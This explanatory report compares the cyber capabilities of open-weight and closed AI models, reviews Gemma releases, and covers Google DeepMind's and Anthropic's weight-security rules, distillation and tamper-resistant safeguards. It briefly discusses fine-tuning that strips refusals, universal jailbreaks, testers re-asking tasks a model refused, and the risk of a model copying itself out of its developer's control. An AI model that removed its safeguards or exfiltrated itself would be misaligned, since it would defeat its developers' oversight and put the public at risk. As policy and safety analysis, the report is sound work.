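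AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does without its source code. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do 18 of them, while eight normally required an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert around 20 hours.

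| Test | Open-weights model | Comparison with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

GLM-5.2 comes from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The headline range is for this model, the best open one at the time. DeepSeek's model was further behind on the long task. Clark took the larger gap on long tasks as a sign that open models can look strong while lacking some of the general ability of closed ones. He may be right, but AISI treats the long tasks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it lacks persistence.

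AISI adds that the results apply only to computer security, and that it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks, and the testers asked again. Amodei was right to tell Kantrowitz that open models aren't free, but they were cheap in these tests, and the cost of DeepSeek's is not much of an obstacle. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's.

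AISI had not yet tested K3, but later did so with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give a lag in months. On average, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

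But K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. In the spring, AISI had described OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, as the second model to finish one of its simulations. Measured by first success instead of typical performance, the open models were about three months behind. The simulated network has no active defenders, so this result shows a danger to small and badly protected organisations more than to large companies. A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker with many such targets.

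Later estimates don't show the gap continuing to shrink. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry places Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. The American developer cited by the House committees estimated in September that Zhipu's newest model was about five months behind Mythos Preview. The methods differ too much to establish a trend, but all the estimates are well under a year.

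### What a one-year delay buys

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model in month 0, and Google follows Hassabis's rule and publishes nothing comparable until month 12. If another developer publishes an equally capable model between months 4 and 7, Google spends the remaining 5 to 8 months withholding an ability that anyone can already get by downloading the other model.

For example, Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a developer following the rule could publish an equivalent model in April 2027. If the American developer's comparison is right, Zhipu's equivalent was available by September 2026, seven months before that.

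The rule still does some good. If Google published its strongest model immediately, the public would have the ability in month 0, so by waiting, Google preserves the 4 to 7 months that defenders have to find and fix their weak points. Publishing would also let other developers build on Google's weights, which might bring their own releases forward. But a delay of a full year requires every developer capable of a frontier-level open release to wait, because the public gets the ability as soon as one of them releases it.

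In 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that the United States might have a two-year lead over China and could use six months of it to make its own models safe. The leading open models are Chinese, and if the US lead is closer to the lag AISI measured, six months of safety work would take up most or all of it.

Zhipu has accepted that some delay is reasonable. On 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The two-week delay was for testing and strengthening the safeguards, but it gives defenders very little time.

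## Company practice on Gemma releases and the protection of weights

Google has published four generations of Gemma since February 2024, while Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. The strongest Gemma trails Google's closed Gemini models by about a year, the delay Hassabis suggested in 2024, though Google may have arrived at it for other reasons. Both companies also have written rules for protecting unreleased weights from theft, but these are looser than one might expect from their leaders' warnings, and they don't stop distillation.

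### Four generations of Gemma

On its *Gemma* page, Google DeepMind describes the family as lightweight open models built from the same technology as Gemini. The largest Gemma model has 31 billion parameters, about a ninetieth of Kimi K3's total.

| Generation | First release | Main sizes, in billions of parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | February 2024 | 2 and 7 | Google's own |
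| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 2, 9 and 27 | Google's own |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 | Google's own |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | 2, 4, 12, 26 and 31 | Apache 2.0 |

*Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, which came out in June and is meant for laptops. In late November, Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* still featured Gemma 4 as the current generation. The newest member of the family is CellGemma, a specialised model released at the start of December. It predicts how cells respond to drugs, according to *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026).

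The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* notes that earlier versions had a more restrictive licence. That licence listed forbidden uses, required anyone who passed on a modified model to include the list, and let Google restrict use by people who broke the terms. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on its open-source blog, announced the move to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that forbids no particular use and that Google can't revoke. Google probably gave up little by dropping the list, since such lists are hard to enforce. But it now can't legally withdraw permission to use its most capable open model, just as it can't in practice recall weights that people have already downloaded.

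In its *Gemma 4* announcement, Google reported over 400 million downloads across all Gemma generations and more than 100,000 modified variants. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) reported in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that downloads had passed one billion by 20 August. Downloads don't measure the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times.

### Gemma's lag behind Gemini

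One way to measure how far Gemma lags behind Gemini is to find the earliest Gemini model that scores about the same as the largest Gemma 4 model. On two tests that Google reported for both, that model is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | Gemma 4 31B (open) |
|---|---|---|
| First available | 25 March 2025 | 2 April 2026 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 84.0% | 84.3% |
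| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects), without tools | 18.8% | 19.5% |

The period from 25 March 2025 to 2 April 2026 is 12 months and 8 days. Two exams are weak evidence for the estimate, and the gap could be wider on long tasks, as the AI Security Institute found for other open models in computer security.

The underlying technology reached the public faster. Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models* dates Gemini 3 Pro to the end of 2025. Gemma 4, which draws on the same research and technology, came out less than half a year later, but with the capabilities of a small model.

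The lag fits Hassabis's suggestion, but it doesn't show that Google follows such a rule. Gemma has to run on hardware that ordinary developers own, and a model that small would trail the largest closed models even if Google had no concerns about misuse. Google has also not published the weights of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which turned a year old in March 2026. So the rule, if there is one, sets a minimum delay for Gemma and doesn't require Google to release the weights of its old flagship models.

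### Dangerous-capability tests for open models

Google tested Gemma 2 for hacking skill, persuasion, the ability to spread copies of itself, and knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The published tests for Gemma 3 were narrower and focused on knowledge of these weapons, because the models had become better at science. Google judged that knowledge to be low.

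Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first external release of a new frontier model. For models below the frontier, including Gemma, Google "may" run a lighter check to decide whether they need the full one. A lighter check makes sense for a model that can run on a phone, but the case is weaker for the 31-billion-parameter version. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in Google's 2025 assessment, an early warning that later versions might reach the critical level. A Gemma model that matches Gemini 2.5 Pro on science questions may be much worse at cyberattacks, but somebody should test whether it is.

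An open model also needs a different kind of test from a closed one, because people who download it can retrain it. OpenAI showed that such a test is feasible in August 2025, when it fine-tuned one of its gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security, and measured the result before publishing the models. Google DeepMind's framework goes partway towards such a test, since the company tries to allow for the tools and extra computing that others might add to a model.

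### Anthropic's unpublished weights

Anthropic has no equivalent of Gemma. As of early December 2026, it had not released the weights of any Claude model, including retired ones. It has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, so it could publish some of them.

Fear of misuse is a good explanation for why Anthropic keeps the weights of its newest models secret, but a poor one for why it withholds its oldest. Amodei doesn't object to harmless open models, and the first Claude models, from 2023, are far weaker than models anyone can now download. Anthropic may worry that old weights would reveal how it builds new models, or it may see no commercial reason to publish them. The tools it released in 2025 for tracing how a model arrives at an answer work on small open models, including a Gemma model.

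### Which capabilities call for which protection

Both companies refer to a security scale devised by the research institute RAND. Security Level 2, or SL2, should stop professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL3 should stop criminal gangs and rogue employees. SL4 should stop most operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 should stop even their highest-priority ones. Google DeepMind adds its own level, SL2+, with extra measures against insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state.

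Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework dates from 17 April, and the company's *Frontier Safety* page still listed it as the newest in July.

| If a model could… | Google DeepMind recommends | Anthropic plans for itself | Anthropic recommends for the industry |
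|---|---|---|---|
| help people with few resources or only basic training make chemical or biological weapons | SL2+ | its existing ASL-3 protections | precautions against opportunistic theft |
| replace the rare experts needed to design new ones | no separate level | at least ASL-3, for more kinds of request | roughly SL4 |
| add greatly to the harm from cyberattacks | SL2+ | no threshold | no threshold |
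| speed up AI research dramatically | SL3 | ambitious security research and logging of all critical development work | roughly SL4 |
| fully automate AI research | SL4, if the whole field does the same | as above | roughly SL4 |

The rows don't line up exactly because the companies define the capabilities differently. Even so, it's odd that the cyber row shows no threshold in Anthropic's main safety policy, since cyber capability was why the company kept Mythos Preview from general release.

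Google DeepMind stops at SL2+ security for models that could help people make weapons. It argues that the people who would gain most from such a model have little money or skill, so they are unlikely to be good at stealing one. This argument holds only if the thief keeps the model private. A state agency or a disgruntled employee could steal the weights and post them online, where amateurs could get them without any hacking skill. For cyberattacks, the company accepts that states might want the model, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the harm. It therefore considers the benefit of stronger security too small to justify slowing innovation.

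Weight security also protects against actions by the model itself. Google DeepMind mentions the risk that a model could copy itself outside the company's control, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among its measures for blocking harmful actions by its own systems.

### What the rules say about publishing weights

Google DeepMind explicitly allows for open release in its framework, but warns that publishing weights may let people remove any safeguard trained into a model or deployed with it. When a model has reached a critical level, the company can forgo the recommended security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The company must still find the remaining risk of harm acceptable, and may consider what other public models can already do when deciding this.

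If a Chinese developer had already published a model equally good at hacking, Google could reason that one more would add little danger. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, once the least careful one publishes a dangerous model, the others can justify publishing equally dangerous ones. The framework has no fixed waiting period, such as Hassabis's one-year delay. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises the new SL2+ standard but objects that the framework relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. This objection is especially relevant to release decisions, because nobody outside Google has to agree that the benefits outweigh the risks.

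Anthropic's policy has no rule about publishing weights, but its standards make open release of a dangerous model hard to justify. At the first weapons threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights makes a catastrophe caused by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. Publishing the weights would give those people the same access as stealing them.

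Anthropic also allows itself to compare its risks with those other developers impose. If such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. This is more of a check than Google DeepMind describes, although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

### ASL-3 since May 2025

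Anthropic first activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. These protections combine classifiers that block help with weapons with tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls the step precautionary. The company had not shown that the model was dangerous, but it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

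Part of the evidence came from trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and contained far fewer critical failures. A small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight participants and an earlier Claude, had found no evidence that the model helped, so good plans on paper may exaggerate the real danger. But the planning trials bear directly on open weights, because a determined downloader would have a model without safeguards.

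Anthropic described its planned security measures in October 2024. Staff access to weights would be temporary and would require a stated reason, a hardware key and a colleague's approval. Researchers would work through tools that don't expose the weights directly. The company would also plant fake weights to detect anyone who accessed them.

Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to protect against. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. In its policy's changelog, Anthropic writes that the main danger is large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards for any request) than from theft. It adds that few employees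 could steal the weights, though a single leak would be enough.

The largest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came in February 2026 with version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the original policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic now promises a delay mainly when it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or when all its relevant competitors have strong protections and it needs to catch up with them. Karnofsky (2026), writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". An unofficial summary, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says one of Anthropic's reasons was that RAND had concluded that robust protection against state-level attackers was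 "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. By Anthropic's own account, a careful industry would now have security of roughly SL4. Anthropic's policy commits it to research on stronger security and to logging critical development work, but not to reaching that level.

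Anthropic has made firmer progress against jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October an automated system met the company's goal of finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounties combined.

### Distillation

Stealing weights requires copying a very large file out of a secured system. Access rules and hardware keys can make that harder, but they don't prevent distillation, which needs only the text a model gives customers as answers.

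Anthropic was slow to treat distillation as a security problem. In October 2024 it dropped an earlier commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation attacks, saying they had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

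These figures come from Anthropic and support the restrictions Amodei wants. They also suggest why the campaigns are hard to stop. Accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use, so Anthropic has to look for patterns across many accounts. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much each company gained. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the total, but a small set of well-chosen questions can be more useful than a much larger set of dull ones.

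Distillation copies only what appears in the stronger model's outputs, so a classifier that stops Claude from explaining how to make a pathogen also stops a rival from collecting the explanation. Rivals can still copy Claude's programming skill, because Anthropic sells access to it, and much of hacking depends on that skill. The rival's model then has only the safeguards that its own developer adds. If that developer publishes the weights, some of Claude's ability becomes public without anyone stealing Claude's weights. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei objects less to the open weights than to an authoritarian state's backing of these distillation operations.

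### Safeguards that might survive publication

Nobody has yet fully met Amodei's 2023 challenge to publish weights with guardrails that are hard to remove. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals because training it to refuse leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Researchers have tried to train refusals that resist fine-tuning, but others have repeatedly undone them by slightly changing the fine-tuning method.

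A more promising approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous information in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. This hardly affected the model's general abilities, and it still resisted learning the material after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. But the model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, such as a pasted document, and a well-resourced attacker could train it for longer.

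In his July statement, Amodei cites recent research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as one of several possibly promising ways to make open models safer. Modular training aims to confine a kind of knowledge to its own part of the network while the model learns. A developer could then publish the model without the part that holds, say, advanced virology, and keep the complete version for vetted laboratories. To produce the same two versions by filtering the training data, the developer would have to train two models.

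Either method could change how an open model fares in a mandatory test. Evaluators who assume that downloaders will strip out every refusal would still find little dangerous biological knowledge, so the model might pass without anyone controlling how people use it. Both methods are much harder to apply to computer security, because finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes nearly the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. A developer who removed that knowledge would be left with a poor programming model.
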